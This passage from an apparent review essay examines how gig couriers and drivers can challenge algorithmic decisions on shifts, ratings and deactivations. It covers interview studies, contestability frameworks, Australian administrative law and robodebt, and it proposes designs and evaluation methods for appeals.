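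Courier D would need both an appeal, to remove the two app failures, and other couriers' logs, to show whether the app fails mostly on older phones.

Ayyub's case shows that an appeal can sometimes uncover a general rule, if the tribunal has the power to ask how the platform calculated a score. Uber Eats had also used its undisclosed method on other couriers, but the order restored only Ayyub's account. Any other courier whose rating fell below 85% because of the method would have had to apply separately within 21 days of losing access, probably without knowing the method existed. A union with couriers' pooled rating histories could have identified the others affected.

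## Interviews, consultations and design studies on what a challenge needs

Records of appeals leave out workers who gave up or never found out how to appeal, but interviews can reach them. For *The Algorithmic-Human Manager* (2026), Kumar and Narayanan interviewed 16 drivers, couriers and home-service workers around Delhi and in Bengaluru, and 21 platform executives, business leaders, union organisers and researchers.

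All the workers brought up the chat support in their apps. It worked well for urgent problems during a job, such as contacting a customer, but badly for disputes about pay, penalties and blocked accounts. In these disputes, workers complained of having no deadline, no reasons or no proper solution. One said of a chatbot that it "does not listen to or understand our issues". Workers wanted to phone a person and get an answer within a fixed time. Companies used to have local staff whom workers could visit, but cut most of these jobs after the pandemic.

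Many workers believed that people controlled their orders and pay through the app. They mentioned supervisors, store managers and "a team in Bangalore". A courier who thinks a manager is withholding orders will look for someone to persuade, even though the cause may be a rule that nobody on duty can change. A notice should therefore make clear whether software or a person made the decision.

Platforms told to hire more reviewers can point to real constraints. Business leaders described high staff turnover, and some workers let others use their accounts. Platforms try to detect this with selfie checks, which also check for the company uniform. One worker said his platform had penalised him for not wearing the company T-shirt when he was wearing it, a dispute an employee could have settled by looking at the photo. Another said a friend sometimes worked on his account without the check detecting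 it.

### A notice that a worker can answer

Kumar and Narayanan also compiled a catalogue of harmful app designs. It includes one-line notices of a "policy violation" with no evidence, and appeals that have unclear deadlines and are hidden behind several taps. These examples don't come from quoted interviews, although one interviewee did say that platforms sometimes deactivate workers without explanation.

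Their alternative is a "Deactivation Card", which puts the rule, the evidence, the effect and an appeal button on one screen. In their mock-up, a platform suspends a worker for 72 hours under its fraud policy because a selfie taken at 14:22 during a particular order did not match. The worker can see the photo and has 48 hours to appeal. The app then shows the reviewer's name, the progress of the appeal and the deadline for a decision.

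This would be a big improvement on a one-line notice, but the mock-up's time limits are poorly chosen. A review can take up to 72 hours, so an innocent worker could serve the whole suspension before winning. A worker who is ill for two days could miss the deadline to appeal, whereas Australian workers have 21 days to take a deactivation to the tribunal. According to the card, earnings are also unaffected. This can only be true of money already earned, since a suspended worker can't take new jobs, and the design includes no compensation for the lost days. Rao and colleagues, who built FareShare to calculate such losses, note that few studies address the financial harm of deactivation.

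The card's appeal process includes a checklist of required proofs. This helps workers who don't know what to send, but it could shut out those who don't have them. Huang and Grote distinguish information enough to start a review from information enough to overturn a decision. Courier D could start a review with a screenshot of the crashed app. The crash log that would settle the matter is on the platform's servers, so the platform should have to look it up rather than demand it from D.

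Kumar and Narayanan also propose letting workers attach a reason to an incident that affects their rating, such as an unresponsive customer. The app would automatically record delays caused by restaurants, traffic or heavy rain. If D could report "app not working" on the evening of the failure, D would have a dated record long before the shift list came out. Some couriers would misuse the option, but the platform could check their reports against its crash logs.

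### Help from someone else

For *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes to holidaymakers. Each read an invented letter from their city, which had used AI to help identify their home as an illegal rental. The letter warned of a fine of up to €21,750 and gave them six weeks to object by phone.

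Participants wanted to discuss the decision with officials and outsiders such as legal advisers, because they could not make sense of it from the information alone. They also wanted support from other people in the same position, and to know who was responsible. The Indian workers wanted similar things, although the renters had much less at stake because their dispute was imagined.

People with less money or education may need help even to begin a challenge. Karusala, Upadhyay and colleagues, in *Understanding Contestability on the Margins*, studied how people pursue claims to free land and housing in rural India and to affordable housing in American cities. They suggest that a system ask applicants whether they want to be connected to a helper, instead of just displaying a phone number. This requires paying for enough helpers. For workers, the helper could be a union representative, like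 those who assist deactivated drivers in Seattle.

Karusala and colleagues also suggest that software prompt for more information when a case is close to the boundary between acceptance and refusal. C and D are only two points apart, so a delivery platform could ask them to check their attendance records before it publishes the list. Neither would then have to appeal after losing a shift.

People who help workers challenge decisions also need suitable tools. *Humans in the Contestability Loop* (2026) describes an interface designed with social counsellors, who help people understand and contest the results of a system for detecting welfare fraud. A union representative who handles many cases could use a similar interface to notice that ten couriers have lost shifts because of the same app failure.

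### The fear of punishment for complaining

A courier who objects to a platform's decision may worry that the platform will respond by offering less work. One of Kumar and Narayanan's interviewees said that platforms had sometimes deactivated workers who raised concerns or joined protests. Another said that companies could remove a worker from a WhatsApp group for complaining, which would also cut the worker off from colleagues. The researchers did not investigate individual cases, so these accounts can't show how common retaliation is, but even a few known cases could discourage others from complaining.

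The EU's Platform Work Directive prohibits retaliation, but a worker may not be able to detect it. A courier would notice being deactivated, but one who gets fewer orders after a complaint can't tell whether the complaint was the reason. Comparing orders before and after complaints wouldn't show the cause either, because people may complain when their orders are already falling. The best protection is to keep complaints out of the data the allocation model uses and away from the staff who run it. An auditor can then check which data the model receives, instead of trying to infer a motive.

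A representative can also complain about a rule on behalf of many couriers without naming them. Leaving out the name wouldn't work for D's false absences, because the platform has to know whose record to correct.

### Who may challenge what, and before whom

In 2019 the Australian government consulted the public on draft ethical principles for AI. One principle called for an efficient process for people to challenge "the use or output of the algorithm". *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) analysed the 65 published responses that discussed this or related ideas, such as appeals and compensation. Most came from universities and the private sector, including Microsoft and Adobe, so they are better evidence of what organisations expect than of what affected people want.

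Some respondents saw the ability to challenge a decision as valuable in itself, and others as a way to achieve fairness or accountability. They broadly agreed that it protects individuals against more powerful decision-makers. Most had in mind the procedures already used to challenge human decisions, such as internal complaints, ombudsmen and courts. Lyons and colleagues note that these may be the best procedures available, or just the ones people know. Respondents disagreed about the scope a challenge should have.

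| Question | Narrower answer | Broader answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who may challenge? | The person affected | Also groups, representatives and people whom the system may affect later |
| What may they challenge? | The use or output of the algorithm | Also its design, training data and rules, and its effects on groups |
| Who reviews the challenge? | The organisation that made the decision | A regulator, an ombudsman or a court |

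The organisation that made a decision can usually correct it fastest, but Adobe warned that compulsory internal reviews could burden small businesses. National Australia Bank warned that a human who remakes a decision may be biased, and that others may be unable to reproduce the result. The Law Council of Australia suggested that complaints about companies go first to the company and then to an independent regulator. This seems sensible for platforms if the company has a short deadline and the regulator can order a correction.

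Australia's "robodebt" scheme shows what can go wrong when people can challenge only their own cases. For four years, the government used software to compare welfare payments with tax returns and demand money back. It sent letters pressing people to prove that they owed nothing, although the law required the government to prove the debt. Many recipients never appealed. A tribunal cancelled some debts because of problems with the whole system, but the government kept using it. The government conceded that the system was unlawful and agreed to refunds only after a class action.

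Workers sometimes change a rule without any formal procedure. While Kumar and Narayanan were in Delhi, couriers went on strike by switching off their accounts. The strikers said the company had cut their pay while new recruits earned more for the same work. Some couriers whose pay had not changed joined them, and the company raised pay. A strike can win changes that no individual appeal could, but its success depends on how much the company needs the workers that day. It would do little for a single courier wrongly recorded as absent.

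Competition also makes it harder for workers to act together. *Co-Designing Alternatives for the Future of Gig Worker Well-Being* (Hsieh, Karger and colleagues, 2023) cites research on online groups in which workers shared experiences but had reason to withhold useful information. C might hesitate to help D prove that the app failed, because D's correction would take a shift from C. Both could more easily support a campaign to stop counting app failures against anyone.

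People also disagree about how much a platform should disclose. One Indian worker doubted that workers would understand the algorithms even if companies explained them. Several respondents in Australia wanted new laws to limit trade secrecy, while Microsoft preferred explanations suited to the recipient. *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt* (2024), on public defenders who face AI evidence in court, helps to reconcile these views by summarising research showing that the information people need depends on who is challenging, what they are challenging and when. D needs the four recorded absences. A union disputing the rule needs the weights, the definition of an absence and figures on app failures. An independent reviewer may also need C's file.

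### What platforms can learn from administrative law

Administrative law governs how people can challenge government decisions, such as those about a visa or a welfare payment. A companion paper, *Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021), lists features of the Australian system and turns each into questions for designers of appeals against algorithmic decisions. The right-hand column below applies the list to the evening shifts.

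| Australian administrative law | A possible equivalent for courier D |
|---|---|
| A person generally needs to be affected by a decision to appeal | D can appeal, and so can C after losing the shift to D |
| It is good practice to let people respond before an unfavourable decision | The platform publishes a provisional list and invites corrections |
| The notice explains how to ask for a review | The message "no shift" includes a link to the appeal |
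| A statement of reasons gives the facts, the evidence and the reasoning | "16 of 20 shifts worked", the log for each absence, and 84 points against a cut-off of 86 |
| Some reviewers can make a new decision, while others can only check its legality and send it back | The reviewer can change D's score to 90 |

A provisional list would be particularly useful because it reduces the harm to workers displaced by a correction. Suppose the platform publishes it on Monday, accepts corrections until Tuesday evening and issues the final list on Wednesday for Friday's shifts. If D reports the false absences on Tuesday, C still ends up without a shift, but the platform has not yet promised C one. But everyone waits two days longer to learn when they will work. A provisional list can't be used for taxi trips, because software has to assign them within seconds.

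Lyons and colleagues also describe a case in Houston, Texas, where the school district used software to evaluate teachers and ended some of their contracts. Twelve teachers and their union successfully argued in court that they could not meaningfully challenge this because the company behind the software kept its method secret. A formal right to appeal would not have helped them much without something like a statement of reasons.

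The list is an early draft based on the lead author's legal training and experience in government. The comparison is still useful because governments have had decades to find out where appeals fail. Australia also has an ombudsman who can investigate problems that don't show up in individual cases. A platform with a good appeals desk but no ombudsman could correct the same mistake for hundreds of couriers one at a time.

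### Designing for challenges from the start

In *Human intervention in automated decision-making* (2019), Almada argues that companies should plan for challenges at every stage of a system's development. Otherwise, people may lack the information they need to use their right to human intervention, and the intervention may introduce bias. Almada also suggests involving a representative sample of affected people in the design. For example, if the platform had asked couriers how to define an absence, one of them would probably have mentioned that the app crashes.

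Alfrink and colleagues drew on the literature to build a framework of five features and six development practices that make a system easier to challenge. The features include explanations, human review and tools for outside scrutiny. The practices include debating design choices with people who disagree and monitoring the system once it is in use. *Contestable Camera Cars* (2023) applies the framework to an imagined city system. The paper notes that nobody had validated the framework and that it gives practitioners too little guidance.

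Aler Tubella and colleagues propose writing a system's requirements precisely enough for software to check a contested decision against them. Their example is Lufthansa, whose pricing algorithm raised fares by up to 30% after a competitor went bankrupt. The German competition authority cleared Lufthansa but did not accept the algorithm's autonomy as an excuse. The researchers replace the vague requirement that fares be comparable to earlier ones with the rule that they stay within 30% of the five-year average for the same route and day.

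A delivery platform could similarly specify that an absence doesn't count if its log shows that the app crashed in the first 15 minutes of the shift. Checking only contested decisions would reduce the work involved. But if the specification counted app failures as absences, D's score would pass the check. The researchers recommend consulting users and regulators about the rules where possible. For a delivery platform, those consulted should include couriers.

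Workers and researchers have tried to redesign such systems. Hsieh and colleagues describe Turkopticon, a widely used browser plug-in for people who do small online tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk. It lets workers review the clients who post the tasks, including those who unfairly reject finished work. A review doesn't recover the lost payment, but it can warn other workers. Bates and colleagues held two rounds of workshops in which British cycle couriers identified problems with their work and devised alternatives.

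For their own workshops, Hsieh and colleagues recruited eight gig workers, seven regulators and advocates, and five platform employees, among them designers, managers and engineers. Participants discussed a series of problems and possible solutions in quick succession, then proposed and ranked their own. The researchers concluded that improvements would require new technology, changes in the law and cooperation between platforms. The workshops covered workers' well-being in general, so the results are only a rough guide to appeals. The five platform employees also can't commit their companies to anything.

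They cite a finding that some drivers avoid dashboard cameras because passengers who dislike being filmed may give them poor ratings. These drivers have to choose between protecting their rating and collecting evidence they may need for an appeal. A platform that relies on passengers' complaints to deactivate drivers should therefore allow cameras where the law permits, and disregard ratings given because of them.

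### Whether the designs would correct mistakes

Interviews are good for finding problems that designers have overlooked, such as a chatbot that can't handle a pay dispute, but they can't show whether a new notice or appeal would get more wrong decisions reversed. People may not know what would help them, and a design that seems sound can fail in use, as FareShare did when some drivers' records never arrived.

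Making appeals easier could also overwhelm the reviewers. Suppose a platform wrongly blocks 100 workers a month. With a one-line notice, 20 appeal and 10 get their accounts back. With a Deactivation Card, 60 appeal, but the platform hires no extra staff, and the hurried reviewers again restore only 10 accounts. Workers might well prefer the card in interviews, and might also rate it as fairer in experiments, even though 90 of the 100 mistakes would remain uncorrected in both cases.

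A platform could test the card by giving it to a random half of the workers it blocks and the old notice to the rest. Independent investigators would check a sample of cases from both groups, including workers who never appealed. They would compare how many wrongful and justified blocks the platform lifted in each group, how long this took and how much lost pay it refunded. Each group would need its own reviewers, with equal time per blocked worker, because extra appeals from workers with the card would otherwise slow reviews for the other group.
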